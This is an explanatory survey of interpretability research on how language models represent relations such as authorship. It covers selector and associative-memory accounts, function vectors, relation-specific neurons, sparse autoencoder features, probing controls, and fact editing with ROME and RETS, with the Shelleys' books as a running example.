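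$$\sum_{\ell=1}^{R}\Big([\mathbf{v}_\ell - f_\ell]_+ - [-\mathbf{v}_\ell - f_\ell]_+\Big), \qquad f_\ell = 2\,|\ell - j|$$

Here $\mathbf{v}_\ell$ is the code in block $\ell$, and $[\,\cdot\,]_+$ turns negative numbers into zeros. In the requested block, $f_\ell$ is 0 and the expression returns the code unchanged. In every other block, $f_\ell$ is at least 2, which is larger than any number in the code, so both brackets are zero and the expression returns zero.

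The Shelleys' books make a small example, with shortened codes and without the final entry. Let Mary's code be $(1, 1)$ and Percy's $(1, -1)$, with the author's block before the preface writer's. The embedding for *Frankenstein* is then $(1, 1, 1, -1)$ and that for *Posthumous Poems* is $(1, -1, 1, 1)$. A question about the preface removes the first block of each, which leaves the correct answers, $(1, -1)$, or Percy, for *Frankenstein* and $(1, 1)$, or Mary, for *Posthumous Poems*.

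The dimension can be so small because a code is a list of $6\log_2 N$ numbers, each 1 or −1, so there are $N^6$ possible codes and the network needs only $N$. The proof shows that $N$ codes can be chosen so that the dot product of any two different codes is at most $4.5\log_2 N$. The dot product of a code with itself is $6\log_2 N$, so the right attribute always gets the highest score. Each subject needs one code per relation, so the dimension is $R \times 6\log_2 N$. With 4,096 attributes, a code has 72 numbers, and doubling the number of attributes adds six more.

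The facts still take up space in the $N$ subject embeddings, so the total number of parameters is similar to that of a network that stores them elsewhere. The MLP can be smaller because it only has to select an attribute and doesn't need to store any facts.

A proof that such a network exists doesn't show that training would produce one. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore trained one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 subjects, with up to 16 relations. These models learned every fact with embeddings of only 128 numbers, compared with the 1,153 in the construction for 16 relations. The researchers then tested whether the MLP was a general selector by freezing it and swapping the facts:

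1. For each relation, they fitted a linear map $W_r$ that reads the answer's vector from the subject's embedding.
2. They froze the trained model and drew a new set of random facts.
3. They calculated a new embedding for each subject, from which the old maps would read the new answers.

In the third step, they used

$$\mathbf{s}_{\text{new}} = (\mathbf{a}_1, \ldots, \mathbf{a}_R)\,[\,W_1 \mid \cdots \mid W_R\,]^{+}$$

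where $\mathbf{a}_r$ is the vector for the new answer to relation $r$, and the superscript $+$ denotes an approximate inverse. Without any further training, the frozen MLP answered a substantial share of the new questions correctly. An MLP that had memorised the old facts would have done no better than chance.

The errors of models that were too small also fit this account. With 16 relations and embeddings of 48 numbers, a model answered 59% of questions correctly, and 84% of its errors were correct answers to another question about the same subject. A comparable error would be naming Percy Shelley as the author of *Frankenstein*. If the errors were random, only 0.37% would be of this kind.

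### Storing the facts in the weights

Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, place the facts in the model's weights. In their account, every subject, relation and answer has a fixed random vector, and a matrix stores links between them:

$$W = \sum_x \mathbf{u}_{f(x)}\,\mathbf{e}_x^{\top}$$

Here $\mathbf{e}_x$ is the vector for item $x$, and $\mathbf{u}_{f(x)}$ is the vector for the item linked to it. Random vectors with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular to each other, so multiplying $W$ by $\mathbf{e}_x$ gives $\mathbf{u}_{f(x)}$ plus a little noise. The researchers prove that such a matrix can store a number of links roughly proportional to its number of parameters.

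They describe two ways to answer questions with this kind of memory. One uses only attention. It links a subject to the sum of all its answers and a relation to the sum of all the answers it can have, so only the right answer gets support from both. This is essentially the additive mechanism that Chughtai and colleagues found. It depends on the assumption that no answer belongs to two relations. Both Shelleys write books and prefaces, so each would get support from both the title and the relation, and the two would tie.

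The other design adds the subject's vector to the relation's vector, and an MLP maps each sum to its own answer. This is a lookup table with a separate entry for every pair of subject and relation, so it must grow with the number of facts. In principle, it could answer correctly about both of the Shelleys' books, because "*Frankenstein*, author" and "*Frankenstein*, preface" are different entries.

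Nichani and colleagues also analysed the order in which a simplified model learns. When there are many more subjects than relations, the model goes through a stage in which it ignores the subject. Asked for the capital of France, it names a random capital. At the same stage, a model asked who wrote a particular novel would presumably name some novelist.

Ravfogel and colleagues compared the two accounts by training some models with fixed random subject embeddings, so that the facts had to be stored in the weights. For 16 relations, these models needed embeddings of 512 numbers instead of 128. With eight relations and an MLP of fixed width, the dimension they needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of subjects, whereas with learned embeddings it grew only with the logarithm of that number. Swapping the facts no longer worked, and accuracy on the new ones was close to chance.

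The selector account is plausible for large language models because they can adjust their embeddings, but both accounts may be right about different layers. A title such as "The Last Man" consists of several tokens, so its attributes come together only at an intermediate layer. Early MLPs could work as lookup tables that load these attributes into the hidden state, and later layers could then select one of them.

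Loading an attribute such as "German" into the bundle seems to take several layers. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B complete prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". They let only some layers process her name and gave the others states from a prompt about Bill Gates. Most facts needed more than one layer, and often these layers weren't adjacent. For most facts, a different and deeper set of layers could also produce the answer.

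It is less certain whether the bundle in a large model has separate parts for separate relations. Ravfogel and colleagues trained linear probes on five such models. The probes could often read an answer from the subject's state, but they did worst on films. When the researchers repeated the test on facts from Wikipedia that three of the models could recall, the probes' top prediction was the first token of the right answer 53 to 55% of the time, compared with 14 to 18% for a baseline that always gave the most common answer.

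Missing knowledge can't fully explain the weak film results, because when Ravfogel and colleagues trained a small model on the same facts until it could recall 99.4% of them, probes on its embeddings still scored 56% for films and 85% for people. A more likely cause is that many film relations have people's names as answers, and a probe trained on a few hundred films will have seen few of the names it has to predict for new ones. Authorship would have the same problem, since its answers are also people's names.

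Even a good score would not show how the bundle is structured. A probe for directors might find a part of the state reserved for the director, or it might pick out whichever name in the bundle usually belongs to directors. The researchers acknowledge that their evidence from large models is correlational, since they swapped facts only in the small models they had trained.

### Moving the relation to another prompt

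If the relation forms a separate signal at the end of the prompt, researchers should be able to copy it into a prompt about a different subject. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, did this for relations that a prompt demonstrates by example. They gave models lists of pairs, such as countries and their capitals, and averaged the output of each attention head at the final token. They then shuffled the answers in the lists, which usually made the model fail, and checked which heads' averages helped restore the right answer. They call the sum of these averages, from 10 heads in GPT-J, a function vector.

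Adding this vector to a prompt that contained only a new word or name often made the model carry out the task. Across six tasks, including capitals, antonyms and French translation, accuracy rose from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model.

A function vector does more than favour words of the right type. Many of the vectors promoted the typical answers to their task, but Todd and colleagues found that this information alone wasn't enough to reconstruct the vectors. The vectors also lost most of their effect when added in late layers, which suggests that they trigger further computation. A pure $B(r, o)$ term could raise the scores of suitable answers directly, without that computation.

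Wang, Whyte and Xu (2024), in *Locating and Extracting Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, took Mistral 7B's hidden states at the last token of a prompt such as "Given France, the capital of this one is" and inserted them into a prompt about another country and another relation. When they stopped copying between layers 9 and 17, the model correctly applied the copied relation to the new subject 82 to 91% of the time across ten relations. When they continued to layer 18 or beyond, it gave the original subject's answer 87 to 98% of the time. The last token therefore seems to carry the relation for several layers before it carries the answer.

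Later studies found the same order in other models. *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (2024) describes middle layers in which the last token encodes the relation and the language of the answer, but not yet the answer. *Relation Before Entity* (Agarwal, 2026) tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters by copying the last token's state from one question into another. For example, copying it from a question about the language of Japan into one about the capital of France can produce "French" if only the relation transfers, or "Japanese" if the whole answer does. At the best middle layer for each model, copying transferred only the relation 79 to 86% of the time and the whole answer at most 11%. The relation began to control the output 10 to 16 layers before the subject did.

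These experiments separate the relation from the subject, but most don't distinguish a specific relation from a type of answer. A signal that favoured language names would also produce the answer "French" to a question about France.

Wang's study comes closest to a harder test with two relations between fictional characters, a superhero's true name and a superhero's enemy, which both have names as answers. When the researchers inserted these relations into unrelated questions about the same hero, the model answered correctly about 72% of the time for each, the lowest figures among the 11 relations they tested. This is some evidence for a signal specific to each relation, though a villain's alias is easy to tell apart from an ordinary name. A stricter test would be to copy the signal from a question about another book's preface into "Frankenstein was written by" and check whether the answer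 changes to Percy Shelley.

The inserted signal for a company's chief executive worked 80% of the time, even though Hernandez and colleagues' linear map for that relation reproduced only 6% of GPT-J's answers. The studies used different models and scoring, but the results suggest that a relation can have a usable signal at the last token without a good linear map from subject to object. So a poor linear map for authorship would not rule out a specific signal for it.

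Later results also show limits to how general these signals are. According to *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025), function vectors in Qwen3 models tend to be active only at particular tokens, such as the colon before an answer, and the researchers couldn't get them to work in Gemma 3. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) reports that models use partly different attention heads for instructions and examples. A list of books and authors may therefore produce a different signal than the words "was written by" do.

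Word order also matters. Wang and colleagues found a smaller gap between relation and subject when the relation came first, as in "Tell me that the capital of France is". In that order, attention can carry the relation to the subject's position. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) reports a similar effect with dates, in which naming a year in the prompt makes the subject's state favour the answer that was valid in that year. So in "The author of Frankenstein is", selection could begin at "Frankenstein", and the bundle of attributes there may differ from the one in "Frankenstein was written by".

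### Whether a selector counts as storing authorship

One could object that a model which needs the word "written" to produce the name Mary Shelley has only stored a collection of names under "Frankenstein", and that the prompt supplies the relation. Subject heads support this view because they promote basketball even when the correct answer is a country. If the model combines such a collection with a general preference for writers, it has stored an association and a type of answer, but it doesn't represent the fact that Mary Shelley wrote this book.

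The opposing view is that any store of facts needs a query to retrieve them, but holds them beforehand. A library catalogue lists each book's author and editor even when nobody is looking them up. The selector in Ravfogel's small models is the same for every subject, so it can't contain the fact that Mary wrote *Frankenstein* and Percy wrote the preface. When the researchers changed the subjects' embeddings, the same selector returned different facts, so the information about who did what must have been in the embeddings before any question arrived.

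Both views can be right, because they describe different kinds of bundle. Let $\mathbf{a}_r$ be the vector for the person in role $r$, and let $M_r$ be a matrix that puts that vector in the place reserved for the role. The two possibilities are

$$\mathbf{s} = \sum_r \mathbf{a}_r \qquad\text{or}\qquad \mathbf{s} = \sum_r M_r\,\mathbf{a}_r$$

Under the first formula, the Shelleys contribute the same sum to the bundles for *Frankenstein* and *Posthumous Poems*, because Mary plus Percy equals Percy plus Mary. No later selector could recover their roles from either bundle. Under the second formula, exchanging their roles changes the bundle. Such a bundle stores authorship in the sense of the relation hypothesis, even if the model needs a prompt to read it.

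A lookup table with an entry for each pair of subject and relation would also count, although it stores its facts in the weights and the subject's state need not contain the author's name. If a model gives the right author and preface writer for both of the Shelleys' books without help from the prompt, it must have stored their roles in one of these forms or a mixture of them. A model can name Mary Shelley as *Frankenstein*'s author without using either form.

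## Where relation information is found: neurons, attention heads and learned features

If a language model represents authorship as a distinct relation, some part of the model might be dedicated to it. That part should be active for any book and author, however the sentence is worded, but not for neighbouring relations, such as editing a book or writing its preface. Switching it off should stop the model from naming authors but leave its other knowledge about the same books intact. Failing to find such a part wouldn't show that the model lacks the relation, because many components that also do other work could represent it together.

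Researchers have come close to this standard for entities. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for single neurons tied to one person or place. A neuron is a unit of an MLP that computes a number from the hidden state and adds a fixed vector, scaled by that number, to the residual stream. They measured recall on a scale where 1 is normal and 0 is the model's recall for an unfamiliar name. In Qwen2.5 7B, they found a neuron for Barack Obama. When they multiplied its activity by −3, recall of facts about Obama fell to 0.12, while recall of facts about Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. They found neurons with such selective effects for 131 of 200 entities.

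They also ran the test in reverse, replacing the name in a question with "X" and activating the entity's neuron at that position. The right answer was among the model's top five next tokens for 63% of the questions it could normally answer, compared with 2% when they activated another entity's neuron. The effects were weaker in the other six models they tried. The evidence for relations is less clear.

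### Neurons chosen for a relation

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked for neurons specific to one relation in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. They used 12 of the relations that Hernandez and colleagues had collected, including a company's chief executive and a person's father, but not authorship. For each relation, they took prompts such as "The CEO of NVIDIA is? Answer:" and four times as many prompts about other relations. They averaged each neuron's output over a prompt's tokens, then ranked the prompts by that neuron's average. If a neuron is specific to chief executives, prompts about them should rank highest.

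They scored each ranking by its average precision:

$$\mathrm{AP} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{i}{k_i}$$

Here $n$ is the number of prompts about the relation, and $k_i$ is the rank of the $i$th one. If a set of ten prompts contains two about chief executives, and these rank first and fourth for a neuron, its score is $(1/1 + 2/4)/2 = 0.75$. With many prompts, a neuron with random outputs would score about 0.2. For each relation, the researchers selected the 3,000 neurons with the highest scores, about 0.4% of the 835,584 MLP neurons in the smaller model. Most were in the middle layers.

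They then set the outputs of these neurons to zero and asked 50 new questions about each relation. Accuracy fell noticeably for most relations, while switching off 3,000 random neurons made little difference. The new questions were about different subjects, so the neurons can't just store the facts the researchers used to find them. The researchers had used only English prompts to choose the neurons, but switching them off also lowered accuracy in most of the five other languages tested. This suggests that many of the neurons respond to more than particular English words.

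The number of neurons that mattered depended on the relation. Switching off 50 reduced accuracy on stars and their constellations from 80% to 50%, but the smaller model still named about 20% of people's occupations correctly with 50,000 switched off. The relation between products and companies, the closest of the 12 to authorship, was also resistant, and the larger model's accuracy on it levelled off as more neurons were switched off.

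The results also suggest some redundancy among the neurons. The smaller model could still answer 103 questions without the top 1,000 neurons but not without the top 3,000. When Liu and colleagues switched off only the additional 2,000, the model failed on just 25 of these questions, so either group of neurons was apparently enough to answer most of them.

The neurons were less specific than their name suggests. In the smaller model, the sets for a person's father and mother shared 2,053 of their 3,000 neurons, while two random sets would share about 11. Switching off the father neurons also made the model worse at naming mothers. Part of the overlap may arise because the prompts for both relations are about many of the same people, mostly celebrities.

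The selection method also does little to exclude neurons that respond to both the father and mother relations. If the comparison prompts came evenly from the other 11 relations, there would be about 36 prompts about mothers for every 100 about fathers. A neuron that responded equally to these two relations and to no others would have an average precision of about 0.73, far above chance. A search for authorship neurons would have the same weakness unless many of its comparison prompts were about editors, translators and preface writers.

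Switching off the neurons for one relation often affected others, and not always for the worse. Without the neurons for an athlete's sport, both models were much worse at naming the athlete's position, but the reverse did not hold. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model has to determine the sport before the position. Switching off the constellation neurons hurt answers about which continent a landmark is on, even though those two relations have much less in common. But switching off the neurons for any of five other relations made the smaller model better at naming mothers. The pattern of effects also differed between the two models, even though they had the same training data.

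Some of this overlap probably reflects the types of subject and answer. When the researchers used the same method to find neurons for concepts such as "company", these overlapped with the neurons for the relation between a company and its chief executive. But most neurons appeared only in concept sets or only in relation sets, so types can't account for all the relation neurons. A set chosen for authorship would probably include neurons for books, people's names and creative work, along with some more specific to authorship.

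Even neurons perfectly specific to one relation might only help the model understand the question. A model that can no longer process "written by" will fail on every question with those words, even if its facts about authors are intact. Liu and colleagues suppose that such neurons detect a relation in the text and guide the answer. The neurons could do this as a selector, without storing who wrote what.

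### Attention heads and relations stated in the text

Popovič and Färber looked at attention heads instead, but they tested their probes on sentences that stated the relation. They read the heads' outputs just before the model wrote the second entity. In an ordinary sentence, the words that define the relation might come only after that point, so Popovič and Färber first gave the model the sentence with both entities blanked out and asked it to write the sentence again with the blanks filled in.

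The probe's best accuracy in choosing among five relations was 91.09%, in Llama 3.1 8B. Accuracy was 86.8% when the probe used the attention layers' total output, without separating the heads, and about 65% when it received only what the heads had copied from the subject's last token. Most of the useful information therefore seems to come from elsewhere in the sentence. The comparison slightly understates the subject's contribution, because the model doesn't always use the token that the dataset marks. In a sentence about the mythical World Serpent, for example, the probe relied on the creature's other name, Jörmungandr.

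An accuracy of 65% is still well above chance, but a probe could do well by recognising the type of subject rather than the relation. The data come from FewRel, a collection of sentences labelled with relations, and the 16 relations in the part they used often have different types of subject. If the subject is a star, for example, the relation is probably to its constellation, and if it is a bridge, to the river it crosses.

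Popovič and Färber then made the probe choose among all 16 relations, none of which is authorship. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of the probe's predictions of a relation that were right with the share of that relation's examples it found. The second column gives the number of different objects each relation has in Wikidata, a public database of facts.

| Relation | Distinct objects in Wikidata | F1, Llama 3.1 8B (%) | F1, Qwen3 4B (%) |
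|---|---|---|---|
| Constellation | 88 | 99 | 99 |
| Crosses (a bridge and a river) | 15,572 | 90 | 82 |
| Sport | 2,170 | 76 | 75 |
| Main subject | 524,961 | 62 | 55 |
| Child | 1,216,423 | 48 | 46 |
| Mother | 371,609 | 47 | 44 |
| Spouse | 826,642 | 41 | 38 |
| Part of | 576,931 | 40 | 27 |

Mother, child and spouse all connect one person to another, so entity types don't help to separate them. A probe that detected only a family relation and guessed among these three would be right about a third of the time, and the actual scores are not far above that. One difficult example sentence describes a woman as the wife of the actor Jackie Shroff and the mother of Tiger Shroff. The correct label for the two Shroffs is "child", but the words just before the second name are "mother of".

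Scores tended to be lower for relations with more possible objects, relations whose pairs of entities are also connected in other ways, and relations for which the probe relied on many heads instead of a few. Popovič and Färber suggest that the model may represent several relations between the same two entities in overlapping directions, but they can't rule out other explanations. Authorship resembles these difficult relations because it has a very large number of possible objects, and a writer may also be the illustrator or translator of the same book.

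They also checked whether the probes relied on words typical of a relation's training examples. Only 5 to 8% of the errors fitted that pattern closely. This doesn't show that the probes had found the signal the model uses to recall facts, because a sentence can express a relation in many other words. A high score for "author" in such a test would show that the model had encoded what the sentence says about a book and a person, but not that it could name the author of *Frankenstein* if the sentence didn't.

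### Features for "wrote" and "author of"

Both searches start with a list of relations. A sparse autoencoder instead looks for recurring patterns in a model's hidden states without being told what to find. It is a small network that learns to rebuild each hidden state from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions:

$$\mathbf{h} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_{j=1}^{m} z_j\,\mathbf{d}_j$$

Here $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant vector, $\mathbf{d}_j$ is the direction for feature $j$, and $z_j$ is its activation. Training minimises the error in the rebuilt state plus a penalty on the activations that keeps most of them at zero at any one token. *Position* (2025) justifies this on the grounds that a large collection of text covers a great many concepts, but a single sentence usually contains only a few.

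Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of such features, includes one for "wrote" in the smallest GPT-2 model. Two language models labelled it, one as people being involved in writing or authoring and the other as instances of the word "wrote". The second label is closer. The feature marks a family of words, and the ones it promotes most are "wrote", "writes", "write" and "penned". The autoencoder reads the hidden state before the first layer, before attention has moved any information between positions. The state at "wrote" is therefore the same in "Mary Shelley wrote Frankenstein" as in "Anna wrote a shopping list", if the word is at the same position, so the feature can't contain information about who wrote what.

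The feature labelled "authors of books or articles" comes from layer 5, so it can depend on earlier words. Its strongest activations on Neuronpedia are all on the word "of" in "author of". The table shows its activation on the preposition in selected phrases.

| Phrase | Activation |
|---|---|
| "author of" a book on politics | 34.7 |
| "author of" a bill | 27.2 |
| "cannot be the author of" | 19.2 |
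| "writer of" a film | 16.1 |
| "creator of" an animated series | 13.9 |
| "developer of" a game | 11.4 |
| "recipient of" awards | 7.3 |
| "director of" an institute | 3.6 |

The feature responds to more than a single word, because its activation at "of" depends on the noun before it. It also activates, more weakly, for other ways of making something. But it stays fairly active in a sentence denying that someone is the author, and none of the listed examples contains "wrote" or "written by". The evidence fits a detector for "author of" and similar phrases better than one for authorship in any wording.

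The feature also can't identify a particular fact. In "Mary Shelley, author of Frankenstein", it would activate at "of", before the title appears. Later layers could use it as a sign that the name of a work is coming. For "Frankenstein was written by", the model would need some other signal, or a more general feature in a later layer.

A plausible label for a feature is weak evidence that the model uses that feature. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders in which some parts stayed at or near random values. These scored 0.87 on a standard measure of how interpretable the features are, compared with 0.90 for normal autoencoders. On a test of targeted changes to the model's answers, the partly random autoencoders scored 0.73 and the normal ones 0.72. In artificial data where the researchers knew the true features, three of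 four kinds of autoencoder accounted for about 71% of the variation but found only 7 to 9% of the features.

*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) describes a stricter test, in which researchers define concepts, such as the word "actor" as the subject of a sentence, before looking at the features. They then measure how often a feature is more active when its concept is present than when it is absent. For authorship, they could define "Mary Shelley as author" and "Mary Shelley as preface writer" and check whether any feature separates them.

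### Where new facts enter the answer

Another approach is to teach a model new facts and find which of the changed weights it needs to recall them. In *Multiple Streams of Relation Extraction*, Nief, Richardson and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four models on text about invented films with real actors. The models then had to name a co-star of the actor given in a prompt. The researchers ran the original model but swapped in the fine-tuned weights at selected token positions, a method they call dynamic weight grafting. Unlike activation patching, grafting doesn't overwrite the information a hidden state has already accumulated.

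All four models recovered nearly all of the fine-tuned accuracy when they used the fine-tuned weights only at the first actor's name and the last token. Accuracy was close to zero when they used these weights at every other position instead. An answer counted as correct if its first token was among the model's top five predictions.

The first position corresponds to enrichment and the second to recall just before the answer. Sometimes grafting one position was enough. Grafting only the last token gave 53% accuracy in Gemma, and grafting only the actor's name gave 28% in GPT-2 XL. In Gemma, the end of the prompt could therefore often supply the co-star even when the actor's state came from the original weights, which had never been trained on the films. This is closer to a table lookup at the end of the prompt than to the 2023 account by Geva and colleagues, in which late attention heads extract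 the answer from an enriched subject.

To find which components are responsible for recall, Nief and colleagues copied individual components from a model that had learned the co-star facts into one that had learned the same kind of task without those facts. In Gemma and Llama 3, copying the MLPs in the last quarter of the layers, together with the matrices that convert the attention heads' results into additions to the residual stream, restored most of the accuracy.

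The tests only required the model to name co-stars, so a general link between two actors' names could produce the same results. Researchers could test whether relations are stored separately by teaching a model who wrote each of a set of invented books and who wrote each book's preface. If grafting one group of weights restored only the model's recall of the authors, and grafting another restored only its recall of the preface writers, that would be strong evidence that the model stores the two relations separately.

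In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) followed ten relations through 40 stages in the training of OLMo 7B. One was authorship, with 13 facts about books such as *Life of Pi*. For seven relations, mostly about places, average accuracy on the first token reached 80% after about 104 billion tokens of training. The three relations with people's names as answers (authors, film directors and chief executives) took about 293 billion tokens to reach the same accuracy. At around that stage, the right name was usually among the model's top ten candidates even when it wasn't first. They think names take longer because the training text contains many more prominent people than prominent places.

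They also traced which attention heads contributed to each prediction. Early in training, 94 of the model's 1,024 heads had a general role, 8 contributed mainly to answers for a particular relation, and 11 to answers for single facts. Late in training, these numbers were 233, 78 and 99. Specialised roles were less stable than general ones. From one stage to the next, relation heads kept their role 72% of the time and single-fact heads 48%, compared with 95% for general heads.

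These relation heads don't meet the standard for localising authorship, because the definition allows one head to serve several relations. A head that promotes people's names could count as a relation head for authors, directors and chief executives, and the prompts for all three contain the word "name". The researchers also didn't switch off any heads to see which answers would change.

### Controls for a claim about authorship

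A random baseline can rule out that any disturbance of the same size would have the same effect. Agarwal calculated directions for changing one relation into another, such as from a country's capital to its language, by taking the difference between the average states for prompts about each relation, using the same subjects. Adding these directions in the middle layers produced the intended answer 62 to 77% of the time, while random directions did so at most 1.5% of the time. A signal for the type of answer could also produce this difference, so a better comparison for authorship would be an equally strong change towards preface writers, tested on the same books.

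Removing a direction is harder to interpret than adding one, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, gives a simple example. Let $y$ be 1 for a question about the author and 0 for one about the preface, and suppose the hidden state records it twice. Removing the direction that a probe has found then changes

$$(y, y) \quad\text{to}\quad (0, y)$$

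The original probe now fails, but a new one can recover $y$ from the second number. If the model's answers don't change, this shows only that the model did not need the first copy of $y$, since it may still be using the second.

The same thing happened in small models trained on tasks such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested. After Jiang removed a probe's direction, new probes almost always regained the original accuracy. Jiang therefore kept removing directions until no linear probe did better than chance. Two pretrained models then lost 71% and 89% of their accuracy on the task, but less than 3% when Jiang instead removed the same number of random directions. Anyone who removes an "author" direction should likewise check that a new probe can't recover the relation.

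Probes need controls of their own, because some of their success may come from the probe itself. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes studies in which probes could extract substantial information even from random features. One control, which Hewitt and Liang introduced in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), is to train the same probe on random labels. They assigned each word a random label and kept it the same wherever the word appeared, so that the probe could succeed only by memorising. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

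$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on random labels}$$

For authorship, one could give each book title a random label. If a probe scored 90% on the real labels and 85% on the random ones, its selectivity would be only 5 percentage points, and most of its accuracy could come from memorising titles.

A control with random labels doesn't show whether a probe relies on the wording of the prompts. *Excess Separability* (2026) therefore also calls for a comparison with the best classifier that uses only surface differences between the two sets of texts. That comparison matters for Popovič and Färber's result because they note that existing methods for classifying relations in the same dataset can exceed 97%. Their probes show that the heads' outputs contain much of the information in the sentence, but a reader could get at least as much from the sentence itself.

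Finally, a probe can score highly by giving the same answer every time. If 90 of 100 test questions ask about authors and 10 about preface writers, a probe that always chooses "author" is right 90% of the time. Averaging its accuracy on the two relations, 100% and 0%, gives 50%, which shows that it hasn't distinguished them. In one of Jiang's tests, with very uneven labels, the two scores differed by up to 55 percentage points. Many authors also write their own prefaces, so a model that always named the author could do well on preface questions unless the test left those books out.

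## What editing one fact does to the subject's other relations

Researchers can change a single fact in a trained model and check which other answers change. Suppose they make a model name Jane Austen as the author of *Frankenstein*. If the model stores authorship as a specific relation, it should still name Percy Shelley as the preface writer and James Whale as the film's director. Answers that depend on authorship should change, so the father of the book's author should now be George Austen instead of William Godwin. If the model stores only an association, a stronger link between "Frankenstein" and "Austen" should make her name appear in answers about the preface and the film too.

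The argument depends on the edit changing the model's stored representation of the fact. An editing method might instead leave that representation unchanged and add something new.

### How ROME writes a new fact

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). The researchers first used causal tracing to choose where to edit. In GPT-2 XL, adding noise to the subject's words lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points over 1,000 facts. Restoring a single hidden state, at layer 15 on the subject's last token, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of the effect at that position came from the MLPs, not from attention.

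ROME therefore edits the MLP of one middle layer. It treats the second of the MLP's two matrices, $W$, as a store that turns a key $\mathbf{k}$ (the pattern of neuron activity for a subject) into a value $W\mathbf{k}$ (information about that subject). An edit has three steps:

1. Find the key $\mathbf{k}_*$ by averaging the neuron activity at the subject's last token over 50 short random texts that end with the subject's name.
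2. Search for a value $\mathbf{v}_*$ that makes the model complete the prompt with the new object. A penalty discourages changes to how the model continues "Frankenstein is a", so that it still treats the book as a book.
3. Change $W$ so that it returns $\mathbf{v}_*$ for $\mathbf{k}_*$, while disturbing the values of other keys as little as possible.

The third step has an exact solution:

$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(\mathbf{v}_* - W\mathbf{k}_*)(C^{-1}\mathbf{k}_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}\mathbf{k}_*)^{\top}\mathbf{k}_*}$$

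Here $C$ records which neurons tend to be active together in a sample of Wikipedia text. The added matrix has rank one, which means that it can only push the output along one direction. For any key $\mathbf{k}$, the output changes by

$$(\hat{W} - W)\mathbf{k} = \frac{\mathbf{k}_*^{\top}C^{-1}\mathbf{k}}{\mathbf{k}_*^{\top}C^{-1}\mathbf{k}_*}\,(\mathbf{v}_* - W\mathbf{k}_*)$$

The fraction is 1 for the edited subject and near 0 for subjects with very different keys. If we ignore $C$ and take $(1, 0)$ as the key for *Frankenstein* and $(0.2, 1)$ for *Dracula*, then *Dracula* receives a fifth of the change.

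The state at "Frankenstein" doesn't depend on the words that follow, so the edit adds the same vector whether the prompt continues with "was written by" or "was directed by". For the edit to change only authorship, later layers must extract "Austen" from $\mathbf{v}_*$ when the prompt is about authorship and ignore $\mathbf{v}_*$ otherwise. $\mathbf{v}_*$ isn't optimized for this, because the search for it uses only authorship prompts and the "is a" prompt about the book.

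Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, their collection of false facts. Across 7,500 edits to GPT-2 XL, the new object became more probable than the old one for practically all the edited prompts and 96% of rewordings. To check for side effects, they asked the same question about similar subjects. The right answer was still more probable than the new object 75% of the time, compared with 78% before editing. These checks did not cover the edited subject's other relations.

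### Leaks into the subject's other relations

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Relation Also Knows*, added the missing check of a subject's other relations. When they used ROME to change the footballer Marco Reus's citizenship from Germany to Britain, the model also gave Britain-related answers about his wife and other relations, and its answer for his club changed from Borussia Dortmund to Manchester United. When they edited GPT-2 XL to make Lionel Messi's native language Chinese, its answer for his club changed from FC Barcelona to Shanghai Shenhua.

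To measure such leaks, they took other facts about each edited subject and counted how often the model's original answer remained more probable than the edit's new object. For example, if an edit about Messi had "Chinese" as its new object, the model would still have to rate "FC Barcelona" as more probable than "Chinese" when asked for his club. An unedited model scores 100% by construction. After ROME edits, GPT-2 XL scored 41%, GPT-J 49% and Llama 2 7B 54%.

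These scores are better evidence of association than the examples are. In the examples, the change of club could be a reasonable inference from the new citizenship, since British citizens are more likely than Germans to play for Manchester United. But a new citizenship is no reason to give "Chinese" as the name of a football club. However, the measure misses some leaks, because "Shanghai Shenhua" counts as an error only if "Chinese" also overtakes "FC Barcelona".

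*Relation Also Knows* attributes the leaks to where ROME makes its edit, at the subject's last token, before the model has processed the words that name the relation. When the researchers added noise to those words in GPT-2 XL, restoring the MLP output at the last of them had an average effect of 2.2 percentage points, compared with at most 0.06 at any other token. However, the last relation word was also the end of the prompt, where the model forms its answer in any case, which weakens the comparison as evidence.

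Their remedy, RETS, makes a similar edit in a middle-to-late layer, at the last word of the relation, such as "of" in "Marco Reus is a citizen of". By that layer, attention has brought information about the subject to that word's position. RETS also has a constraint meant to protect answers about other subjects. The table gives the percentage of tests each method passed.

| Test | GPT-2 XL, ROME | GPT-2 XL, RETS | GPT-J, ROME | GPT-J, RETS | Llama 2 7B, ROME | Llama 2 7B, RETS |
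|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited prompt | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 98.3 |
| Rewordings | 96.4 | 71.5 | 99.0 | 74.2 | 93.4 | 74.6 |
| Same relation, other subjects | 76.0 | 68.6 | 79.4 | 65.5 | 77.4 | 72.3 |
| Same subject, other relations | 41.1 | 78.5 | 48.5 | 83.3 | 53.6 | 83.1 |

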